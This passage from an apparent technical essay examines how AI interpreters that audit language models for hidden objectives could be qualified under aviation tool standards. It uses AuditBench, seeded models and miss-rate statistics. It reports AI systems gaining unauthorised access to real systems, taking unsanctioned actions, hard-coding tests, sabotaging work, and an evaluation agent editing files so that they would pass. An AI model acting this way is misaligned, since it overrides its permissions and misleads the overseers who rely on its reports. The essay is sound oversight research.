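Evidence from incidents is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no case of similar severity beyond the four the company already knew about. On those figures, serious misbehaviour is very rare.

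The rate was much higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic had reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment when it released the model, but an average across many situations can be low even when the rate in one of them is high.

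None of these incidents proves that a model had a hidden objective, so they give no direct estimate of *p*. But they do weaken a developer's grounds for assuming that *p* is small.

A small *p* is also less reassuring for a model than for an aircraft component. A coding error in one component stays in that component, whereas a hidden objective in the assistant is present in every copy the company runs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that several independent but flawed arguments may together make a decent case that an AI system is safe. But their own case requires a setting that can tolerate some errors, such as that of a research agent in an isolated data centre that its developers regularly reset. The general release of a coding assistant is not such a setting.

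### Would other checks catch a miss?

Two of the incidents show that a second check can work. In one, AISI's testers observed behaviour in Mythos 5 that was not obvious from the company's low overall rating. In the other, the AI agent Anthropic relied on for its first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

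But the fourth incident happened in January, about seven months earlier, and nobody had assembled the files to check the agent's work. In aviation, the later checks are planned and take place before the aircraft carries passengers.

Monitoring after release might also catch a hidden objective. Anthropic's Risk Report concludes that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. That protection is useful, but it would be weak support for leniency at the highest integrity level.

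A more basic reason to doubt that *r* is small is that the behavioural tests may well miss any hidden objective that the interpreter misses. Developers want interpreters because a model with a hidden objective may behave well whenever it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests for destructive actions during coding, the written descriptions of activations showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The human researchers might do better than the behavioural tests, especially with access to the training data, but the company would need evidence of that.

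Invented figures show how much *r* matters. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of having a hidden objective, and the interpreter misses half of such objectives. If the other audits miss one in five of the objectives the interpreter misses, the chance of releasing the assistant with an undetected objective is 0.1%. Dropping the other audits raises that chance to 0.5%, which justifies a stricter grade for the replacement use. If the other audits instead miss nine in ten, dropping them raises the chance only from 0.45% to 0.5%.

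In that second case, the one-audit and replacement uses are almost equally risky, yet DO-178C assigns TQL-5 to the one-audit use and the stricter TQL-4 to the replacement use. TQL-5 is then too lenient, because the company is relying almost entirely on the interpreter even though it has kept all three audits. Before claiming TQL-5 for the one-audit use, a company should therefore measure how often the other audits succeed on seeded models, which it has trained to have known hidden objectives, when the interpreter has failed on them.

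## Specifying the agent's job and measuring how often it misses

A company seeking TQL-5 for an interpreter needs tool operational requirements and a set of tests with known answers. For a coding-rule checker, both come almost directly from the text of the rules. No such text exists for hidden objectives, so the company must decide what the interpreter has to report and then train models with known hidden objectives to test it on.

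### Writing a requirement that a test can check

MISRA's Rule 17.2 gives a checker the requirement "report every function that calls itself, directly or through other functions". An engineer can write a short program that breaks the rule, and any other engineer will agree that it does. By contrast, no set of tests could show that an interpreter meets the requirement "report any hidden objective in the subject model", because "any" includes objectives nobody has thought of. Engineers could also disagree about how often a model must behave oddly before it counts as having an objective, and how well it must conceal the objective for it to count as hidden.

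They would also have to agree on whether an interpreter must find the motivation behind a behaviour or only the behaviour itself. Anthropic has trained a test model in which a single motivation causes dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An interpreter that reports only the chocolate has not found the motivation that explains it.

A narrower requirement can start from one behaviour. The coding assistant in the previous section has the objective of getting high scores by cheating. One way to cheat is to hard-code the tests, which means writing a program that returns the answers the visible tests expect without solving the problem. A company might draft these requirements for an interpreter that looks for hard-coding (the figures are invented):

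| | Requirement | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Report "found" if the subject model hard-codes at least 20% of the coding tasks it cannot solve and presents the results as genuine solutions | Seeded models that hard-code at various rates from 20% up |
| H2 | Report "not found" if it hard-codes fewer than 2% of them | Clean models, including some that the company has retrained on harmless data |
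| H3 | With "found", supply prompts that make the model hard-code | A separate program runs the prompts |
| H4 | Report "inconclusive" if a measuring tool fails, or if the budget runs out before the planned experiments are complete | Runs with a broken tool; runs with a tiny budget |
| H5 | List the prompts and the parts of the model examined | Comparison of the list with the log |
| H6 | Meet H1 to H5 on retrained versions of the company's own base model, with a stated language model, instructions, tools and budget | All the tests above, in that setup |

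H4 and H5 have the same purpose as the rule checker's requirement to list any file it could not read. Without them, an interpreter that had examined almost nothing could still report "not found".

The company should also set a maximum miss rate, which DO-330 doesn't require, and a maximum false-alarm rate. It might allow at most 1 miss in 10 and 1 false alarm in 20. Test writers can list the awkward forms recursion takes, but they can't list every way training might lead a model to hard-code, so they have to test a sample and count the misses.

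The narrow wording limits the credit the company can claim. "Not found" would mean only that the assistant does not often hard-code tests, so an assistant that got high scores by flattering the graders would pass. To cover other behaviours, the company would have to write more requirements or rely on the other audits, just as a team finds another way to check the coding rules that its checker doesn't enforce.

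### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. These include hard-coding test cases, flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then used two methods to train the model not to confess. They planted it with either sample conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The milder method trained the model on rewritten answers that reveal nothing, and the tougher method also penalised the original confessions.

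The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the subject model, and in most settings it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each subject model in each of 13 tool settings, or 896 runs per setting.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs with a correct guess |
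|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the subject model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages that the subject model invents, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the subject model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which adds a pattern linked to honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

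The three best tools don't use the subject model's internals. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped much less, and the agent is an AI interpreter only when it has one of them. On the easiest models, which learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, also with the milder training, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did about 3.5 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

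The success rate depended heavily on the planting method and the training against confession. Averaged over all tools, it fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations.

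Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. A company should therefore judge its interpreter by the group of models on which the interpreter does worst. In AuditBench, the average miss rate for that group is nearly 80%.

Several features of the test made it easier for the agent. It had ten guesses, and it knew that every model had a planted behaviour. It could not answer "not found", so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also tuned the tools on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, and the published results include behaviours from that set. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might find considerably more.

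### Why a good tool may not help the agent

An agent can fail to reach the right answer even when a white-box tool reveals the right evidence. On the models that hard-code test cases, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap".

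Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the helper model, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the transcripts from the automated behavioural test then questioned the subject model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led agents to follow false leads.

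When the agent follows up a clue well, the gain can be large. One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

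A company therefore has to measure an interpreter's miss rate by testing the whole agent, not just its tools. The test has to use the same language model, instructions, tools and budget as real audits, which is why H6 fixes all four.

### Anthropic's auditing agents and natural language autoencoders

In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that could chat with a subject model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested the agent on a model that had a hidden goal and that human teams had already investigated. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

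The equal-confidence principle requires comparing the agent with the people it would replace. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, since their result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The agent may also perform worse on new cases than it did in testing, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same model.

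One of the project's other two agents wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The 88% measures success at testing for a known problem, so it doesn't indicate how far to trust a "not found" result from an open-ended investigation, where the agent has to find an unknown one.

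Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, outperformed earlier interpretability tools in a harder version of this kind of test. Anthropic gave an auditor the model whose odd behaviours came from a single motivation, but not the training data that had planted it. Without the autoencoders, the auditor found the motivation in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. With them, it succeeded in 12% to 15%, so it still missed the motivation at least 85% of the time.

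Part of the difficulty may come from how developers train these autoencoders. The training rewards a description if a second model can reconstruct the activation from it, whether or not the description would help an auditor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers that read the activations directly were still better at sorting them into categories.

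Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed this problem through training. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but some of the measures fell, including one for revealing how a model had solved a maths problem. They point out that a description could score well by repeating the text the model was reading. A company that chose its autoencoder by reconstruction score alone could therefore pick one that is worse for audits.

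They also reduced false statements by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last 50 training steps. When they did this from the start, the descriptions became vague.

Retraining the subject model adds another difficulty, because developers train each autoencoder on one particular model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on copies of the subject model retrained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The unchanged autoencoders still worked to some extent, but their descriptions named the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. An interpreter that samples only a few positions could easily miss the word, so the list required by H5 should include the positions it read.

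### Doubtful reference answers and memorised findings

In these tests, the researchers know the right answer because they planted it. Haklay and colleagues instead compared their circuit-analysis agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six circuits. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the two matched. The agent seemed to do well, but Haklay and colleagues found three problems with the comparison.

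**The reference answers may be wrong.** One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for contradicting the paper. The rule-checker tests in Cppcheck also contained a wrong expected answer, but an engineer could determine the right one by reading the rule.

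Planting a behaviour reduces this problem without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not eliminate the odd behaviours that Llama already had. If an agent reports one of those and misses the planted behaviour, the run counts as a failure, even though the finding is true.

**The agent may have memorised the answer.** When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. It never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. To test how far it relied on memory, the researchers mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the data, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less noise, its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it could still detect the pattern.

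AuditBench could develop the same problem, because its models and the descriptions of its behaviours are public. If a future language model had learned the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten different ones at random, one of them would be correct 71% of the time (10 in 14), without the model examining the subject model. The best tool scored 58.0%. A company should keep its own seeded models and their descriptions private, and count only the interpreter's first answer.

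Scoring only the final answer doesn't measure how well an agent investigates. Haklay and colleagues also tried a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and could run no follow-up experiments, and it scored about as well as the agent. The agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts. This matters even more for a "not found" verdict, which reads the same whether the interpreter searched thoroughly or barely at all.

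As a partial remedy, they propose a test that needs no reference answers. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, a program swaps parts of their weights and measures how much the subject model's output changes. A small change supports the claim. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

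### Rerunning the interpreter's experiments

To address the last problem, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or models.

In one project, an AI research agent reported a score of 0.66 for its explanation of a circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and flagged the difference. The researchers traced it to an undisclosed limit in the research agent's code, which had used only the first 20 examples. In another project, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its own figure for the circuit's performance was −4.2%.

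Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. When it could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and reported 51 more that they had overlooked.

These counts give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. MechEvalAgent reported 118 failures, including 67 of the 87 (77%) that the experts found. If it also found 77% of all the failures that exist, there were about 153. Together they reported 138, which leaves about 15 that neither noticed. The number missed is higher if some failures are hard for both to spot, and lower if some of the 51 failures that only MechEvalAgent reported weren't real. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each piece.

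MechEvalAgent needs supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its access to the files. A company would have good reason to test it before using it to help qualify an interpreter.

For a "not found" verdict, this kind of check could confirm that the interpreter ran the experiments on its list and that their results support what it wrote. It couldn't rule out that a different experiment would have found something, so the company still needs to measure the miss rate.

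### How many seeded models a test needs

If an interpreter has a true miss rate of *m*, the chance that it finds the planted behaviour in all of *n* independent seeded models is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below some value, the company needs this chance to be at most 0.05 at that value. For large *n*, this gives an upper limit on *m* of about 3/*n*, so to show a miss rate below 1%, the company must test the interpreter on about 300 models and find no misses.

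Testing the draft requirement of at most 1 miss in 10 takes far fewer models. It takes 29 seeded models if the plan allows no misses, or 46 if it allows one. The company must choose between these plans before it starts, because adding more models after a miss would make a poor interpreter more likely to pass. To show at most 1 false alarm in 20, the company also needs 59 clean models with no false alarms.

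A perfect score on a small test is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that a method ranked the feature for a planted objective first in all six runs. Even if the six runs were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. They were three repeats on each of two model families, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

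In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless versions for comparison. In a blind test, a researcher working from the output of an automated agent that tests behaviour identified all five correctly within two hours. With only three saboteurs and two harmless models, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

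The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. A company that used this test to support qualification could claim credit only for the agent and the researcher together. The test was also easy, because the saboteurs made no special effort to hide.

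AuditBench looks much larger, but the number of independent trials depends on what the company counts. If an interpreter had a perfect score, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be:

| Unit counted as a trial | Number | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 896 | 0.3% |
| Models | 56 | 5.2% |
| Behaviours | 14 | 19% |

Counting runs is clearly wrong, because 16 runs on one model mostly measure how much the interpreter varies on that model. Counting models is also too optimistic, because the four models with the same behaviour share a base model and differ only in their training. An interpreter that never looks for the behaviour will probably miss it in all four. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64.

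A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of models by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of models per behaviour and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a behaviour. With four models per behaviour and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, which puts the upper limit at about 13%. A company can lower that limit more by planting new behaviours than by training more models with the old ones.

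### How much "not found" lowers the risk

A company also needs to know how likely a model is to have a hidden objective when the interpreter has reported none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and the interpreter finds 58% of these and raises no false alarms. It reports "not found" for the 900 clean models and for the 42 whose objectives it missed. A model with a "not found" report has a 42 in 942, or 4.5%, chance of having a hidden objective, compared with 10% before the report.

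If the chance of an objective is *p* beforehand and the agent's miss rate is *m*, the chance after "not found" is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to several detection rates. The lowest two are the upper result with natural language autoencoders and the average for the hardest AuditBench models.

| Share of objectives the interpreter finds | Chance left if it was 10% before | Chance left if it was 1% before |
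|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% | 0.85% |
| 22% | 8.0% | 0.78% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 0.42% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

The last column shows how a weak interpreter can seem reassuring. If a company assumes that only 1% of models have hidden objectives, a clean report leaves the risk below 1% even when the interpreter misses 85% of those models. The company would have been nearly as confident without running the interpreter, because almost all of its confidence comes from the assumption.

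False alarms make a clean report slightly less reassuring. If the interpreter in the example also wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean models, only 720 clean models would get a "not found", and the remaining risk would rise from 4.5% to 5.5%. The 58% is also optimistic for this purpose, because the AuditBench agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

### Whether seeded models resemble natural ones

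All these calculations assume that the interpreter misses natural objectives as often as planted ones. Experiments can also supply known answers about behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran open models mainly on prompts from real users, had an agent flag unexpected answers, and then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`.

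The researchers then showed another model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on seeded models.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. In the natural cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools' output generally included both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder descriptions included the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

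*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from this work that current tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. That is too broad, because white-box tools did help on the easiest AuditBench models, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different job from finding a hidden objective. An objective acquired in ordinary training might still stand out in a model's activations, as a planted one does.

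The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how often an AI interpreter helps identify it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 41.1% of attempts on these models, but in only 16.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

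Both studies suggest that tests on seeded models make interpreters look better than they are. Planting a behaviour can also damage a model, which makes the error in these tests harder to predict. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published seeded models in *How to train your model organism* and found that the models' written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. So an interpreter may miss a behaviour in a damaged model that it would have found in an undamaged one.

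In the same researchers' own medical models, the effect depended on the planted behaviour. The tools found more of a planted racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench as reporting only how often its models show the planted behaviour, although Sheshadri and colleagues also describe checks for damage to instruction-following.

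A company can reduce these problems by planting each behaviour in several ways, including through another model's answers, and by checking that the seeded models still perform like the original. It should report the miss rate for each planting method separately, because an average would hide a method on which the interpreter nearly always fails.

It can also test the interpreter on faults that arose naturally in its own past models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. But Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published successes of this kind and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A fair test would compare the interpreter with a language model that has no access to the model's internals. Past faults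 are also likely to be easier to find than average, because somebody noticed them without a reliable interpreter.

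## Varying outputs, model updates and general-purpose use

A miss rate measured on seeded models applies to a real audit only if the interpreter behaves the same way in the audit as it did in the test. A rule checker meets this condition easily because it gives the same report whenever it reads the same files, changes only when somebody installs a new version, and does one job. An interpreter built on a language model may give a different verdict on a second run, and its developer may replace the model within months. The model can also do many other tasks, so nobody can list everything that might influence its verdict.

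### The determinism rule in aviation

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, let teams qualify only deterministic tools, which it defined as tools that give "the same output for the same input data" whenever they run in the same environment (quoted in Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a 2007 research report for the FAA).

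Companies told Kornecki and colleagues that they didn't know how to demonstrate determinism. One vendor's proof was that people had already built more than 6,000 models with its tool, which had tested determinism "only implicitly". Another reran old tests and checked that nothing had changed. Most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise the subject. The researchers concluded that nobody could realistically test for determinism as the standard defined it.

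The FAA (2003) had already called the strict reading too restrictive in an order to its own staff. Under its wider reading, a tool whose output varies still counts as deterministic if every possible variation is correct. Its example is a diagram editor that stores entries in a sequence the user doesn't control. The files differ from one run to the next, but they all describe the same diagram. The strict reading still applies to any tool that affects the final executable program.

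The wider reading only partly helps an interpreter. If two runs both report that the coding assistant hard-codes tests but offer different prompts as evidence, both reports can be correct. If one run reports "found" and the other "not found", one of them is wrong. The wider reading also assumes that someone can establish whether an output is correct. A program can check a "found" report by running the prompts that requirement H3 calls for, but no such check exists for "not found". And if a company uses the findings directly in retraining, the interpreter affects the final weights, so by analogy the strict reading applies.

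The 2011 revision seems to have turned the rule into something the team must plan for. According to the FAA's guide to the differences between the editions, DO-178C moved and reworded the text of section 12.2 and left the procedure to DO-330. The guide's entries on tool qualification don't mention determinism. In NASA's reconstruction of DO-330's reasoning, produced with the FAA, confidence in a TQL-3 tool depends on factors such as planning, testing and quality assurance, with no separate premise about determinism. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software's paper on TQL-5 still lists the means of ensuring determinism among the matters a certification plan may have to cover. The FAA also revised its 2003 order in *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), so a team should agree with the regulator on what "deterministic" means instead of relying on the older text.

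### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Usually a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Anyone who runs the model can remove this source of variation by always taking the most probable token, called temperature zero, or by using the same random numbers each time.

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together.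 One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and everything after that token may change.

Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

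He then rewrote the routines for three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the new routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new routines.

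This answers Charrier's objection, taken literally, that AI results are probabilistic and so don't fit qualification. A company that runs its own models can meet even DO-178B's strict definition if "the same environment" includes the same hardware, the same routines and the same responses from the interpreter's measuring tools. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep the environment the same.

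### A repeatable agent can still be unpredictable

Kornecki and colleagues suggest replacing "deterministic" with "predictable", partly because engineers could measure how predictable a tool is. A language model can have the first property without the second. A repeatable agent gives the same verdict when somebody repeats exactly the same run, but a company could call it predictable only if it knew from its tests how the agent will behave on inputs that are similar but not identical.

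In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, renaming two parameters in a prompt removed nearly all of a model's wrong answers. An interpreter uses the same general kind of model to read prompts, transcripts and feature descriptions, so small changes in wording can affect it too. If the subject model phrases one answer differently, the interpreter may follow a different lead and miss the hard-coding it would otherwise have found, and it will miss it again on every identical rerun.

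Making an agent repeatable doesn't lower its miss rate. Suppose a sampling agent finds a certain objective in 60% of runs. With its random numbers fixed, it finds that objective either every time or never, depending on the numbers chosen. Fixing the numbers also removes a warning sign, because disagreement between runs would have shown that the verdict was unreliable.

Repeatability is still useful because it lets an assessor replay an audit to confirm that the interpreter did what its log records, and lets an engineer change one thing at a time to find out why the interpreter missed a seeded behaviour.

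### When repeated runs lower the miss rate

If an agent varies, a company can run it several times and investigate whenever any run reports "found". How much this helps depends on whether the misses come from bad luck or from a blind spot. The following table shows three invented interpreters, each of which misses half of all hidden objectives in a single run:

| How often a run finds each objective | Missed after 1 run | After 3 runs | After 5 runs | After 10 runs |
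|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every objective: 50% of runs | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Half the objectives: 90% of runs; the other half: 10% | 50% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Half the objectives: every run; the other half: never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A single-run average can't distinguish these interpreters, so the company has to run the agent many times on each seeded model and record a success rate for each model. An agent that fails all 16 runs on a model could still have a true success rate of up to 17% on that model, so showing that it has a blind spot takes more runs.

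In the AuditBench results, real agents' misses clustered by type of fault. Every run uses the same weights, instructions and tools, so an agent that doesn't test for hard-coding in one run may not do so in another, even with new random numbers. One AuditBench agent with chat alone identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version of the model with that behaviour. At that rate, all ten runs in a set of ten would miss it about half the time. For that behaviour, adding a sparse autoencoder helps far more than adding runs. With the tool, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, and at that rate all ten runs would miss the behaviour about once in 1,000 sets.

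The rule for combining runs also affects error rates. Accepting a single "found" as a positive result increases false alarms. If one run wrongly flags 5% of clean models, ten runs flag 40% of them. A majority vote reduces false alarms, but it is a poor choice for a tool whose main danger is missed errors. If each run has a 10% chance of finding an objective, the chance that at least three of five runs find it is less than 1%. It is better to check every "found" by running the prompts the interpreter supplied, which takes little effort and exposes most false alarms.

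An agent that combines results from several runs can also lose correct findings. Anthropic's investigator, described earlier, found a hidden goal in 13% of single runs and 42% of the time when another agent combined many runs. At a 13% success rate, at least one of four independent runs would find the goal 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined more than four runs, the combining agent probably discarded some correct answers.

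A company can keep the benefits of both variation and repeatability by fixing the variation in advance. It might specify ten sets of random numbers, five wordings of the instructions and a rule for combining the 50 results, and then qualify the procedure as one tool. Anyone can repeat the procedure exactly, and the combined result doesn't depend on a single lucky or unlucky run.

### Reusing a qualification after a change

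DO-330, as summarised by Pothon, distinguishes three situations in which a team wants to reuse earlier qualification work. If nothing has changed, the team can reuse the qualification as it stands. The tool version, data, operational requirements and environments must be the same, and the required TQL must be the same or lower. If only the operational environment has changed, for example because the team has bought new workstations, the team can assess the effect without the tool developer's help. It does this by showing that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the team's own, and by reviewing the team's own tests. If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis must identify which checks the team has to repeat.

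Impact analysis saves work on ordinary programs because engineers can trace what a change affects. If a vendor rewrites the part of a rule checker that looks for recursion, the engineers can show that the part that reads header names has not changed, and repeat only the recursion tests. But in a new version of a language model, every weight may be different. Nobody can show that a particular ability is unaffected, so the company has to repeat every test.

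It should also compare the two versions model by model. Both might miss one seeded model in 46 and pass, but if the new version misses a different one, it has lost an ability the old version had.

Here is how the same rules would apply to the changes that an interpreter is likely to undergo:

| Change | Nearest case in DO-330 | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New processors or serving software | Changed environment | Replay stored runs; repeat all tests if the outputs differ |
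| Edited instructions | Changed tool | All tests, unless the company has already tested that wording |
| New version of the interpreter's language model | Changed tool | All tests |
| New subject model, retrained from the same base model | No change, if the requirements cover it | None, if the seeded models still represent it |
| New subject model from a new base model | Changed requirements, and often a changed tool | New seeded models and all tests |

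Reproducible inference is worth the effort for the change in the first row. If every stored run gives exactly the same text on the new processors, the company has strong evidence that the change made no difference, but if any runs differ, it has to measure the miss rate again.

The FAA's 2003 order addresses aircraft software that airlines may adjust themselves. Where the software has several adjustable values, the order generally accepts only sets of values that somebody has verified together. It doesn't generally accept tests of each value across its range, because nobody can check every combination. The same reasoning would count against a company that treated its instructions as a setting and argued that small edits fell within a range it had already tested. The company could qualify five complete sets of instructions and switch between them, but it would have to test any sixth set assembled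 from their parts.

The tasks at TQL-5 include archiving the tool so that a team can reproduce its results years later. A company that rents the interpreter's language model can't archive the weights. It can ask the provider for a fixed version, but once the provider withdraws that version, the company can no longer run the interpreter it qualified.

New subject models cause the most work. A rule checker is meant to read new files, so no team requalifies it for each one. Requirement H6 similarly lets the interpreter cover any retrained version of the company's own base model. That is reasonable only while the seeded models remain good stand-ins for the release model, and a long new phase of training could make the release model quite unlike them. When the company moves to a new base model, it has to train new seeded models from it and may also need a new natural language autoencoder. The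 most expensive part of the evidence therefore has to be produced again for each new generation of the product.

### Why one test can't stand for a whole class of inputs

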